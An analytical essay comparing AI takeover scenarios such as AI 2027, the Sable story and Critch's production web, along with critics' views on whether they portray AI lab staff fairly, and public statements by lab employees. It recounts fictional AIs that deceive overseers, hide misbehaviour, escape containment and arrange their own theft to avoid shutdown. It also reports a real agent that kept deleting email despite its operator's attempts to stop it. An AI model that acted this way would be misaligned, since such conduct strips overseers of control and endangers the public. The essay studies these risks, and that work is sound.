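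Galvanic's staff never receive a warning that they could explain away. Their mistake, if they made one, was to rely on tests of earlier models. If each of six safeguards has a 10% chance of failing on a new model, and the failures are independent, the chance that all six fail is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. But if all six work only on a model that thinks roughly as its predecessors did, and there is a 10% chance that the new one doesn't, the chance that all six fail is at least 10%. An engineer who had watched all six work on every previous model could easily believe the one-in-a-million figure. These figures are invented, and a story can't establish the real ones, because its writers decide whether the staff get a warning. Readers have to judge whether a system's thinking could change that much in one run.

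The website also has a page on why Galvanic is "insufficiently careful", and the list of questions on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies gives the short answer, "In part because it's realistic." This is consistent with the other explanation, because Yudkowsky and Soares think that Galvanic is more careful than most real companies but less careful than the task requires. They "would guess" that Galvanic takes more care than today's executives, who they say take only as much as they can without slowing down at all. A reader could agree about what the task requires and still think Yudkowsky and Soares are unfair to the companies.

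They also gave Galvanic an easier opponent than they could have. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, they write that Galvanic could simply have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, which they consider entirely plausible. They chose a slow, comprehensible path because a sudden leap would have seemed less believable in fiction.

Better security probably wouldn't have saved Galvanic once Sable existed. *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?* considers a huge effort to secure the internet and the laboratories that make DNA to order, and concludes that it almost surely wouldn't work, because a superintelligence would find another channel. Realistically, it has to be stopped before it exists, so the precaution that matters is not training Sable. Even that would help only if every company refrained, since its authors think the most reckless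 one decides the outcome. If three companies hold back and a fourth doesn't, the fourth builds the superintelligence. *IABIED Book Review* quotes the book as applying its prediction to "any company or group, anywhere on the planet" that uses anything like current techniques.

The video version makes the staff look slightly worse, perhaps unintentionally. AI in Context kept Sable closer to existing models to show that the danger doesn't require a major breakthrough in how models work. In the video, Sable reasons in ordinary text and runs as many separate copies. Using ordinary text removes one of Galvanic's better excuses, because people can at least try to read it, even if there is far too much of it.

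### Engineers as alchemists

The book is much less kind to AI developers outside the story. Its eleventh chapter, on how the labs approach alignment, is titled "An Alchemy, Not a Science", and one of the questions in *Resources for Chapter 11* is how ready the companies are to solve the problem. The comparison is mostly about the state of the field, though it sounds like an insult. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, Yudkowsky and Soares recall that Isaac Newton spent decades on fruitless alchemical research and made himself ill with mercury. Alchemists could be as clever as anybody, but they had no theory they could use to work out which of their hopes were impossible.

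To explain how intelligent people could build something that kills them, Yudkowsky and Soares describe people who have become used to extreme risks, are too optimistic about a pet solution, and may not quite believe their own warnings. They think the cynical account, in which each engineer takes the money because the world will end anyway, is overdone. In their view, ordinary overconfidence is more dangerous with AI, and they write that "The difference with AI isn't that there are especially reckless people at the helm."

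One of their weaker historical examples is the statistician Ronald Fisher, a smoker who disputed the evidence that cigarettes cause lung cancer and later died of colon cancer. They say long-term smokers get colon cancer 39% more often. Taking that figure at face value, the chance that smoking caused his cancer is 0.39/1.39, or about 28%. They admit they don't know whether it did. They also chose people who went wrong, so we can't use the list to estimate how often inventors misjudge their own inventions.

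Their comparison with bridges is more striking. Bridge engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance that something goes "quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10–25%, which is at least 10,000 times higher. But an engineer can eliminate a bridge's risk by not building it, whereas Amodei's estimate includes what other companies and governments do, so most of that risk might remain if Anthropic closed. His estimate therefore doesn't show how much his staff add to the risk, which we would need to know to judge how reckless they are.

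Yudkowsky and Soares answer this sort of defence by noting that AI researchers now say they continue because China would otherwise build the technology first, which isn't what they said when OpenAI began. They also argue that someone who sincerely thought both outcomes were horrible would at least bring up an international treaty. This is decent evidence of motivated reasoning, though the researchers' reason could still be correct even if they found it late.

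They also argue that the field selected its leaders for optimism. In 2015, people who said publicly that they expected superintelligence to destroy the world, and that this was unacceptable, got puzzled looks, and none of them founded OpenAI. That might explain a good deal about founders, but much less about a safety researcher who joined later because she was worried. In the Sable story, this psychology explains why anyone would start the training run, but the events after that don't depend on it.

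### OpenEye and MoogleBook

Joshua Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* (2025) is closer to *AI 2027*. Clymer, an AI safety researcher, compares himself to a mechanic doing last-minute checks before a space launch, whose job is to say what could go wrong. In his story, a company called OpenEye lets its model, U3, reason in a form people can't read because it performs better that way. U3 gains control of the company's computers, and later helps start a war between the United States and China and releases engineered diseases. A more careful OpenEye would have kept the reasoning readable and accepted a weaker model. That might have exposed U3 early on, unless a rival had made the opposite choice.

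In *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022), by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, the developers barely appear. A researcher at a company called MoogleBook starts a large automated search for better models. One of them, HQU, reads online discussions of dangerous AI, considers that it might be the AI they describe, and begins to act as that AI would. It escapes onto the internet before anyone at the company understands what has happened. Gwern is mainly interested in whether the technology could do this, and he links many of the steps to published research. Nobody at MoogleBook overrides a warning, because the company didn't expect to need one. It might have contained HQU if it had treated every large run as potentially dangerous, but few companies did that in 2022, so the researcher is no worse than his peers elsewhere.

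### Stories with nobody to blame

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, begins *What failure looks like* (2019) by doubting the usual picture of a malicious AI that takes its creators by surprise. He describes two slower problems. In the first, machine learning makes it much easier to achieve what people can measure, such as fewer reported crimes or higher reported profits, but helps less with what they really want, such as less crime or a company that creates value. As AI systems take over more decisions, society gets better at improving the numbers and gradually loses its ability to notice and correct the gap between them and what people want.

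The other problem he describes is closer to a takeover in the ordinary sense. Some trained systems may end up seeking influence, and as long as people are watching, the best way to get it is to be useful. Companies and governments come to rely on these systems. Then, under the strain of a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, some of them stop behaving as people expect, and the failures spread faster than anyone can repair them.

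Many people in this story may see that something is wrong, but there may be no single moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. A state that slows down risks falling behind economically and militarily, and its neighbours seem to be doing well by the usual measures. More careful engineers would help with the influence-seeking systems if they could recognise those systems, but they would do less about the measuring problem, which comes from what customers, voters and shareholders reward.

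Andrew Critch takes this further in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). "Multipolar" means that many companies and AI systems hold power and none rules the rest. Companies adopt AI tools first to help their managers and then to replace them. Companies that automate more negotiate and produce faster, so they increasingly trade with each other. Eventually they form what Critch calls a production web, which can supply its own materials, energy and machines without serving human customers. Humans can no longer follow what it does or shut it down, and it gradually uses up things that people need and machines don't, such as drinking water, farmland and oxygen.

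In Critch's story, a director who refuses to automate only loses business to a company that does. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that it leads to the same result whoever fills the roles. We can test whether a plot depends on its characters' faults by replacing the staff with wiser people, and that test is almost built into Critch's idea. Changing the ending would require changing the rules under which all the companies compete.

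The obvious objection is that shareholders need oxygen too, so an AI system that truly served them would surely warn them where this was leading. Either the systems aren't as loyal as they seem, in which case the problems Christiano describes return, or people hear the warning and can't agree on what to do. Critch is interested in the second possibility, which is fair to individual staff but portrays boards, regulators and governments unfavorably.

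### Three American companies instead of one

Most of these stories have one important developer, so the reader can't compare its staff with anyone else's. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is an exception. Steven Veld wrote it, and Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of *AI 2027* were heavily involved in choosing the events. It gives OpenBrain two American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, that are only a month behind. OpenBrain's misaligned model, Agent-4, resists when the company turns against it. Veld also makes alignment slightly easier, the US government somewhat more competent and the AIs more persuasive than in *AI 2027*.

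The three companies respond differently to neuralese, the unreadable form of reasoning from *AI 2027*. OpenBrain adopts it first, and NeuroMorph quickly follows. Elaris tries it but finds that it makes misbehaviour harder to catch. Elaris keeps its model's reasoning readable because it values its reputation for reliable products, so in this case the profit motive favours caution.

NeuroMorph gets an unmistakable warning. A hospital network asks its model, Neuro-2, to update software that dispenses medication. To make the software faster, Neuro-2 removes a rarely triggered safety check, and four intensive-care patients die of overdoses. The logs show that Neuro-2 had identified the danger and didn't report it to the engineers. NeuroMorph immediately withdraws the model and investigates. It finds evidence that cheating by its models had recently seemed to decline largely because it had become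 harder to detect. The company then raises safety's share of its computing power from 4% to 9%, compared with 7% at Elaris and 3% at OpenBrain.

Up to this point, NeuroMorph has seen a warning, believed it and acted on it. But after more training, its staff can't rule out that the next model has only become better at hiding, and they put it to work inside the company anyway because OpenBrain's lead is growing. The narration reads, "There is no time for paranoia." Elaris also compromises a little. Readable reasoning slows it down too much, so it uses NeuroMorph's research to train a neuralese model that seems to behave, and is satisfied with the results. The new model, Elara-3, turns out to be aligned, but Veld says this is partly because he is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team. If the rest of the team is right, Elaris, the most cautious company in the story, has made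 the same mistake as OpenBrain a few months later.

OpenBrain's researchers circulate their memo about Agent-4 at the end of September, as they do in *AI 2027*. This time Agent-4 has prepared for it, and uses its role in the company's cybersecurity to let Chinese hackers steal a copy of it in early October. OpenBrain locks the memory that Agent-4's copies share only after a whistleblower leaks the memo, and by then the stolen copy is out of reach. Later that month, government testers get ambiguous results, but the White House has Agent-4 shut down anyway because it is "more likely than not to be misaligned". These officials are willing to act on a probability, while OpenBrain's leaders in *AI 2027* mostly were not. But Agent-4 survives elsewhere, and the crisis ends in a deal that leaves humans with the Earth and a quarter of space.

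Kokotajlo calls it a flaw in *AI 2027*'s slowdown ending that Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies". This strengthens the suspicion that a sensible vote in October would have come too late. Even perfect judgement at OpenBrain would not remove the threat from DeepCent, whose own misaligned model practically runs the company.

Veld expects that in a closer race, each company would be less willing to slow down and would move computing power away from safety. He gives this little weight in the plot, though, because OpenBrain was spending only 3% on alignment even in *AI 2027*. Competition has a bigger effect in his story by making rival companies rush their models to market, so the public sees what the models can do and sees some of them fail. When the memo leaks, people take it more seriously because of the deaths at the hospital. Competition thus causes the accident and strengthens the response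 to it. Kokotajlo finds the pattern of events "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic", but says that similar things happen quite often in the exercises he runs.

### The stories side by side

The last column applies the test of putting more careful people in the same jobs.

| Story | Main trait given to staff | Step of the chain that breaks | Does the plot depend on careless staff? |
|---|---|---|---|
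| *AI 2027*, race ending | Worried researchers, leaders who are too easily reassured | Belief, then action | Yes, on careless leaders |
| Cotra's Magma | Diligent about everyday safety, naive about takeover | Evidence | Yes, by open assumption |
| Karnofsky's Magma | Conscientious | None has to break, though evidence stays hard to get | No fixed ending; care lowers the risk |
| Sable, in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | More careful than most, but trusting safeguards tested on older models | Evidence | Not after the training run; before it, only if every company holds back |
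| Clymer's OpenEye | Willing to give up readable reasoning for performance | Evidence | Partly |
| Gwern's MoogleBook | Not expecting danger from a routine experiment | Evidence | Partly, though ordinary practice is enough |
| Christiano's slow failure | Reasonable people who rely on what they can measure | Evidence, then action | Mostly no |
| Critch's production web | Sensible competitors who can't stop alone | Action | No |
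| AI Futures Project's three-company race | Varies: Elaris cautious, NeuroMorph responsive but hurried, OpenBrain slow to act | Evidence and action | Partly; one careful company isn't enough |

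## Critics who find the portrayal too harsh, and critics who find it too kind

Readers may find a takeover story reassuring if the takeover depends on careless developers. Inference Magazine's reviewer of *AI 2027* calls the scenario "not so scary" because its bad outcomes depend on leaders acting irresponsibly, and would worry much more about a story in which everyone behaved defensibly and things still went wrong. Other critics think the stories are too kind, because real developers and governments are less competent than the fictional ones and would be easier for an AI to defeat.

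Many other objections are about technology and don't depend on what the staff are like. In *AI 2027*, superhuman coders make research five times faster. The Inference reviewer expects a speedup somewhere between 20% faster and three times faster, because the reviewer thinks labs are mainly short of computing power for experiments, which extra programmers wouldn't fix. Other sceptics doubt that an AI could develop new weapons quickly. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to get from initial design to large-scale production, and a cleverer designer would still have to build factories and wait for test results. If these critics are right, OpenBrain's staff would have more time to notice their mistakes, but that wouldn't change how closely they resemble real lab staff.

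### Would leaders really be that reckless?

The Inference reviewer's criticism of the characters is mostly about those at the top. When Agent-5 offers a decisive advantage over China, the Oversight Committee is "jubilant", and the President later chooses a strategy called "We win, they lose". The reviewer says that great powers don't think like this, that both sides want a stable balance, and that even the belief that one is about to gain a decisive advantage would frighten everyone. Sensible officials, in the reviewer's view, would want each country to be able to check what the other had.

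This criticism is mainly about how the scenario portrays politicians. It also applies to OpenBrain's executives, because they encourage the President, but not to the safety team or the engineers.

The reviewer's historical example is the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who wrote before the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons that the United States should threaten war, or even start one, and set up a world government to stop anyone else from building them. The US government didn't do it, which supports the reviewer's view of how states behave. But if Russell could persuade himself of this, an executive under pressure could do something similar without being a fool or a villain. One reader of the review agrees that leaders wouldn't be so cavalier, but thinks the real risk is each side misunderstanding the other, which could happen even if both were careful.

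The reviewer weakens this reassurance by conceding that it is hard to specify what a responsible leader should do about AI, because there are sensible arguments against pausing, against global governance and against national regulation. The reviewer writes, "From a distance, responsible action and irresponsible action look quite similar." If so, a lab can't avoid disaster just by appointing responsible people, since they may not be able to tell which choice is irresponsible.

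### Why would frightened researchers hand over the work?

Saffron Huang, a researcher on Anthropic's societal impacts team who has also worked at the UK AI Safety Institute, discusses *AI 2027* in Reboot's podcast conversation *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*. Her main complaint is about the scenario's aim of predictive accuracy, not about caricature. She thinks this aim is counterproductive because it makes the outcome feel inevitable and hides the points at which people could change it. A friend who works in AI safety told her the scenario was depressing.

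Huang does, however, question one part of the portrayal of lab staff. In the scenario, AI becomes better at safety research than the safety researchers, so they run huge numbers of copies of it to do the research for them. She asks why people who are terrified of misaligned AI would do this "with insufficient checks."

*AI 2027* partly answers Huang's question. OpenBrain's researchers do check, but their methods aren't good enough and their leaders overrule them. Huang seems to assume that the safety team decides how much checking is enough. A frightened researcher might also delegate the work because the rest of the company will use AI regardless, and safety research done by humans alone would fall hopelessly behind. Still, the researchers do rely too heavily on Agent-3, and Huang is right that this needs explaining. People who have worried about deceptive AI for years would presumably argue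 before trusting an AI with their own jobs.

She also finds the scenario too neat because the US, China, the President, the CEO of OpenBrain and the public each behave as a single unit, though she admits she is being "a little bit unfair". Her host, Jessica, adds that most people are quite strange in some way, that their quirks affect what gets built, and that the scenario leaves these quirks out. This kind of caricature differs from giving everybody the same exaggerated fault. *AI 2027* does mention disagreements among the researchers, but its unnamed characters have no careers or quirks that could explain why two committee members change sides.

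Huang finds it bleak that the fate of the universe depends on two more or less random people. This is hard to reconcile with her other complaint, that the scenario treats the outcome as inevitable, because in it two votes can save humanity. But the scenario doesn't describe how anyone might have persuaded those two people.

Kokotajlo replied to her online. By her account, he said that he didn't want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy, that he didn't expect the scenario to influence events much, and that policy recommendations would come later, when they would make more sense because people would understand where things were heading by default. Huang thinks he underrates his influence and wonders why he didn't publish the recommendations with the scenario. He also told her that he assumes there are "no adults in the room", so a broad public conversation is better than getting a few powerful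 people to pull strings. This doesn't answer her question about the safety researchers, but it helps explain why the scenario portrays its leaders as it does.

### Idiots and alchemists

Clara Collier's *More Was Possible* (2025) reviews *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for the magazine Asterisk. Collier worries about superintelligent AI herself, but she complains that Yudkowsky and Soares mostly repeat an argument from 2005–2008 and pass over the field of safety researchers that has grown up since. Many of these researchers think that AI could take over, but they expect it to improve gradually enough for work on current models to be useful. According to Collier, the book's subtext is that they are all "idiots" whose projects do more to make the idea of catastrophe respectable than to prevent one.

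Her word "idiots" is probably too strong for Yudkowsky and Soares's view, since the alchemists they write about include Isaac Newton. But they also criticize the attitude of the field's optimists, not only their knowledge, when they describe the optimists' talk as "not what engineers sound like when they respect the problem".

Collier answers that the two sides disagree about facts. A researcher who thinks future AIs will resemble current ones can fully respect the problem and still expect today's experiments to help. She is right that optimism alone isn't evidence of disrespect. She even thinks the comparison to alchemists is unfair to the alchemists, whose writings were painfully specific about procedure. She finds no significant difference in tone between Newton's writings on alchemy and those on physics.

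Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of Collier's review by saying that his argument doesn't depend on AI improving very suddenly. Collier disagrees, because she finds it hard to see why humanity would get only one attempt at making a superintelligence safe without a sudden jump. Even if Yudkowsky is right, this only defends the book's conclusion and doesn't show that the researchers who reject it have failed to take the problem seriously.

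Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, are much more hostile to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. They write for the company Mechanize and say critics tell them their work will destroy the world, so they have an obvious interest in the book being wrong. They object that it offers parables instead of evidence. One chapter has about 800 words of conversation between two aliens and over 1,400 words of vignettes about Galvanic and an AI called Mink, but cites almost no experiments on real models.

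Some critics don't object to how the book portrays lab staff, but their argument affects whether the portrayal is fair. They say models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, saw what went wrong and fixed the problems in later versions, which is roughly how cars and planes became safer. If this method continues to work, developers who rely on it are behaving like normal engineers, and a story in which relying on it kills everyone misrepresents them.

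However, people could see these problems, and the models that had them had no chance of taking over. *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes someone who wants to make his co-worker Bob the dictator of a country and first tests him as mock dictator of a town. Bob behaves well, but the townspeople are watching and could still beat him up, so the test doesn't show what he would do with an army.

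Barnett and colleagues would reply that many AIs will fall between powerless and able to conquer the world. Microsoft is in that range now, since nobody can easily switch it off but it couldn't wipe out humanity. As AIs pass through the same range, developers will be able to observe them and correct their mistakes. Bob, likewise, could spend ten years as a real mayor with a real budget. That would be a much better test than a pretend dictatorship, though a patient Bob could pass it too. If AIs are like the patient Bob, the developers' method will eventually fail, however sensibly they apply it.

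There is little evidence that lab staff themselves feel caricatured. Huang, who works at a frontier lab, asks about safety researchers, but only in passing during an hour-long conversation about forecasting. The Inference reviewer complains about cavalier leaders and Collier about contempt for safety researchers, but neither writes as a lab employee. It is plausible that people in the labs generally feel insulted by the stories, but this is an inference from these few remarks.

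### Are the fictional developers too competent?

Ihor Kendiukhov thinks the stories should portray people as much less competent. In *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (2026; ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), he argues that many well-known scenarios are written to persuade readers who doubt that AI could defeat competent humans, and so focus on whether a very intelligent AI could beat a reasonably functional civilisation. He would rather ask whether a moderately intelligent AI could do catastrophic harm to a civilisation that is bad at responding to new technological threats.

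The clearest support for his diagnosis is a story he doesn't list, in which Yudkowsky and Soares made Galvanic careful for much the same reason. Some of the examples he does list fit less well. Gwern's MoogleBook is hardly a competent defence, and one commenter objects that Kokotajlo doesn't regard the US government in *AI 2027* as competent. Someone replying in the same discussion accepts that many scenarios assume incompetence, "just not enough of it".

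Kendiukhov supports his low opinion of the field with a list of real blunders. At OpenAI, a bug reversed the sign of the reward. The people rating the model's answers had given very low scores to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to produce as much of it as possible. The team was asleep during training and found out only when it had finished. At Meta, the director of alignment at the company's superintelligence lab connected an AI agent to her own email. It started deleting messages and continued despite her attempts to stop it, so she had to run to her computer to shut it down.

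These stories are embarrassing, and the second is about someone whose job is to keep AI under control. But a list of blunders doesn't show how often lab staff blunder. Nobody in either case dismissed a warning. The OpenAI team was asleep, and the Meta director tried to intervene at once. The two cases are better evidence that labs give AI systems too much freedom than that staff would ignore a sign of takeover.

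The disasters he wants people to study are much less subtle than those in the usual stories. A ministry tells a lab to switch off its safety filters because they are hurting industry. A company rejects an alignment technique because it would raise costs by 2%. An AI only slightly cleverer than humans works with human sympathisers on a supervirus, partly in public, and the people worried about it have no power to stop them. The AI's goals are recognisably bad, so nobody needs to be deceived.

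The best objection, from a commenter, is that incompetence would also hinder the AI. AI research depends on working chip factories, power stations and software. If AI agents filled the internet with scams and faulty code, they might wreck the AI industry long before they could kill everyone. But this objection assumes that people are about equally competent at everything. A lab could be excellent at training models and poor at security, which is roughly how *AI 2027* describes OpenBrain. Incompetence is more dangerous when it is narrower, because the rest of the project keeps working.

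Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares also work, has a similar complaint. In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, written in a personal capacity, he praises the scenario highly and considers its race ending the only realistic one. But he calls it "optimistic about how sane the world is" and expects worse information security and less concern for safety. In his version, by August 2027 several AI agents have tried to escape their datacenters, lied to their operators or walked into traps, and almost nobody except alignment researchers cares.

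Harms also explains more convincingly than *AI 2027* how leaders might fool themselves. In this account, a model that is sometimes wildly misaligned and sometimes extremely cooperative will remind managers of a difficult employee, so they will try to fix it with better management. Many alarms will go off, but all of them will be ambiguous, and the people in power will gradually learn to ignore them. These leaders are still making a terrible mistake, but most people who have managed anyone could imagine making it.

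He doubts that a lab could keep a project secret, because employees and CEOs love to talk about their successes and companies need to release models to attract talent and investors. By his account, real staff are less disciplined than the 250 people in OpenBrain's silo. That lack of discipline might make the world safer instead of helping the AI, since outsiders would find out sooner what the models could do.

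Yudkowsky's own expectations are lower than the Sable story suggests. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) quotes his post of 1 April 2022, ostensibly an April Fool's joke, in which he says humanity won't solve the alignment problem "or even try very hard", whereas Galvanic, the company in the story, tries quite hard. If he meant it, the story is a poor guide to what he thinks of real companies, and Kendiukhov is right that fiction mostly leaves out this part of the argument.

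Some critics see a different kind of flattery in *AI 2027*. OpenBrain stays ahead of all its rivals, its AI soon takes over the engineers' work and its revenue grows enormously, which is more or less what OpenAI would like investors to believe. Kokotajlo's record counts against this criticism, because he left OpenAI and, as the Inference reviewer notes, blew the whistle on its non-disparagement clause. He could still have absorbed the company's view of its prospects while he worked there. But a company can build AI as well as it claims and still judge danger as badly as its critics fear, and *AI 2027* portrays OpenBrain this way. Its portrayal of AI killing nearly everyone would also be unlikely to attract investors.

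### From "could" to "will"

Critics in both camps often agree about what developers could do but disagree about whether they will. One commenter on Kendiukhov's post thinks this is among the biggest reasons people disagree about how hard alignment is. Optimists say some method could work. Pessimists may accept this and still expect disaster, because they don't think the people involved will be competent enough to use it.

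MIRI's *Takeover Not Required*, another essay that represents only its author's opinion, makes the argument in detail. When people hear that AI might become uncontrollable, they answer that we can stop building it, watch it or switch it off. The author accepts that these are physically possible but says optimists have confused what we could do with what we should expect by default. Hackers might also choose not to attack a bank, but few security consultants would advise the bank to rely on that.

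The author's best evidence about developers is a prediction that failed. Early safety researchers argued about how strictly labs would confine an advanced AI. They thought labs might not isolate it from every network, but were sure nobody would be reckless enough to give it free access to the internet. Labs now routinely let models write and run code, often with only nominal supervision, and outside engineers rush to connect each new release to every tool they have. The researchers had assumed that the average software engineer shared their idea of what was safe. Developers could answer that connecting those models was reasonable because they were too weak to be dangerous. That defence gets weaker as models improve, unless developers' habits change too.

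To explain why the habits might not change, the author imagines two investment firms with equally good AI traders. One has a team that tries to understand every recommendation before acting on it. The other follows its AI blindly and makes far more money because it can trade far more often.

The example leaves out what happens when the AI is wrong. Suppose each trade earns $100 on average, so the careful firm earns $1,000 a day from 10 trades and the blind one earns $100,000 from 1,000. If blind trading also carries a 1% chance each day of losing $10 million, the expected loss is $100,000 a day, which cancels the blind firm's profit. But if the firm would go bankrupt after losing $1 million and leave other people with the rest, its own expected loss is only $10,000 a day, so it still has a reason to trade blindly. Competition therefore rewards carelessness mainly when others bear most of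 the losses. In an AI takeover, the developers would die with everyone else, but they would bear only a tiny share of the total harm.

The rest of the essay is more about society than about labs. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting off electricity nationwide for two minutes in his honour. Critics complained about the cost and the danger, and the plan shrank to a voluntary dimming of lights for one minute. The essay concludes that nobody could coordinate a long shutdown of AI or the internet, especially if people disagreed about whether the threat was real. But in 2020, despite bitter disagreement, many governments closed schools and much of the economy within weeks because of a new virus. Some acted late, but they accepted far greater costs than those of a two-minute blackout.

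A stronger argument is that AI becomes harder to give up as people depend on it more. If a hospital saves 100 patients a week and an AI raises this to 200, then removing the AI means letting 100 more patients die each week, even though the hospital would only be returning to its old standard. This matters because, as with Galvanic's six safeguards, failures that share a cause are much more likely to happen together. If we have five opportunities to stop and a 70% chance of missing each one, the chance of missing all five is about 17% if they are independent, but could be close to 70% if growing dependence causes every miss. The pessimists therefore need to show both that we often fail and that our failures will share a cause.

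Historical examples don't settle the dispute. Yudkowsky and Soares list catastrophic risks that people minimised and ignored, including leaded petrol and Chornobyl. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, answers that history is also full of failed predictions of catastrophe, such as Malthus's warnings about population, the Y2K bug, and Yudkowsky's own claim that nanotechnology would destroy humanity by 2010. The Y2K bug is a slightly odd example, because programmers spent years fixing it beforehand, so it may have been a real problem that people solved. Shariatmadari adds that an overconfident serial doom-monger can still be right, and that the rest of us have every incentive to disbelieve him.

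Another commenter on Kendiukhov's post observes that people who take low-competence scenarios seriously tend to want a pause in AI development, while people who oppose a pause tend not to take them seriously. One could expect incompetence and still prefer remedies other than a pause, but hardly anyone does. This pattern is what we would expect if some people in both camps were choosing their opinion of developers to suit the policy they already preferred.

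### What would decide between them

Much of the evidence each camp cites is also what the other camp would expect. Barnett and his co-authors point to problems that OpenAI fixed, but a hostile or disobedient chatbot is bad for business, so even a company that cared nothing about takeover would fix it. Kendiukhov points to accidents, but even a very careful company would have some. Labs' behavior would be more informative in cases where a warning is serious but ambiguous, acting on it is expensive and a rival is close behind.

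Suppose the pessimists think a lab that receives a serious warning has a 10% chance of delaying its best model by a month, and the optimists think it has a 50% chance. One delay would then multiply the odds that the optimists are right by five, while one decision to carry on would multiply the odds that the pessimists are right by 1.8 (0.9/0.5). These figures are invented, but both camps could write down their real estimates before the next warning. They would also have to agree on what counts as a serious warning and include every case that met the definition, so that neither side counted only the cases that supported its view.

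Harms has made predictions specific enough to check. If AI agents lie to their operators or try to escape, and executives change their plans in response, he is wrong about who will care. If such warning signs become more frequent and the responses get smaller, he is probably right. To investigate Huang's question, we could find out how much of the safety research done by AI a human independently checks, whether that share falls when deadlines are tight, and whether the safety team can refuse to go on. If the team can refuse and does, OpenBrain's researchers are too passive to represent real ones. If it objects and the executives overrule it, *AI 2027* has portrayed both researchers and executives about right.

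Outsiders would need to know why a company made a decision as well as what it decided. If a company delays a model because its lawyers fear a lawsuit, the world is safer for a while, and the optimists could fairly count the delay in their favor. But we would learn little from it about whether the company's leaders believed the warning.

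## What current and former lab employees say about their companies

Lab employees can often say why their company made a decision, which outsiders mostly have to guess. Their testimony could show that they are reckless, too easily reassured, worried but unable to stop, or content with the precautions. Most of those who have spoken publicly since 2024 are worried, and many blame competition. But those who speak publicly are a small and unusual part of the workforce.

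### The departures of 2024

Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's team for controlling AI systems much smarter than people. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote on X that safety had come second to attractive new products and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the company had a lot more to do and promised to do it. Leike complained that the company knew about the problem but gave his team too few resources to work on it, not that anyone had misread a test. He soon joined Anthropic, so he evidently still thought a safety researcher could do good inside a frontier lab.

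Daniel Kokotajlo of *AI 2027* had left OpenAI a month earlier. He refused to sign an agreement not to disparage the company, and stood to lose equity reportedly worth about $1.7 million. The Information reports that OpenAI required departing employees to sign such agreements to keep their vested equity, and that it has since removed the policy. Altman said he was embarrassed by it. Kokotajlo's willingness to lose so much money is good evidence that he was sincere, though he could still be wrong about OpenAI. Others who left before OpenAI removed the policy may have signed, so it is hard to infer anything from their silence.

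In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published a letter asking for a "right to warn" the public. The Hill quotes their complaint that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns "except to the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". They wanted companies to give up non-disparagement agreements that cover risk and to support open criticism. Six signatories stayed anonymous, and South China Morning Post reports that the group wanted protection from retaliation. The signatories disclosed very little evidence, which isn't surprising because they were asking for permission to disclose it. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, agreed that debate was needed and already gave staff an anonymous hotline.

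Some employees had already spoken privately to Gladstone, a consultancy that wrote a report on AI risk for the US government. Its chief executive told TIME that Gladstone had been collecting concerns from researchers who doubted that their organisations would avoid catastrophe by default. One person worried about what Gladstone called a lab's "lax approach to safety". Gladstone named neither the person nor the lab, so outsiders can't check the claim or ask the lab about it.

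Miles Brundage, who had advised OpenAI on its readiness for human-level AI, left in October 2024. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready, and that he didn't think OpenAI's leadership would find this controversial. If he was right about them, they were not credulous. But he added that being on track to be ready in time was a different question. OpenAI's leaders would be reckless only if they went ahead with human-level AI while still unready, and we can't tell from his remark whether they would.

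### A letter that the companies endorsed

On 28 July 2026, employees of rival labs published a joint statement, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories at launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*), and the software developer Simon Willison later recorded 1,324. Signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. They warned that automated AI research might advance faster than people could understand or control the results, and that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone.

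The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing AI progress, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, along with endorsements from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI agreed that the world would need to pace AI progress at some point if it accelerated enough, and Anthropic said its own research pointed to the need for such tools.

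The letter shows that at least a thousand lab employees think they might need to slow down, which is more than *AI 2027* would suggest. Kokotajlo himself became more optimistic about the future, largely because of the letter. But statistics that Mowshowitz quotes, based on LinkedIn headcounts, suggest that only about 4% of the three biggest groups of staff had signed by that evening: 9.8% at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and Google DeepMind. The other 96% may have disagreed, wanted something stronger, been afraid to sign or not heard about it. The headcounts also include many people who don't do research, and senior researchers seem to have signed at a much higher rate.

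Signing was also fairly safe, at least at the companies that supported the letter. Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On launch day, 267 of the 1,134 signatories (24%) were anonymous, according to a copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026). In 2024, 46% of the much smaller group of signatories were anonymous. The new letter contained little criticism of any particular company, so the fall may not mean that labs had become more tolerant of criticism.

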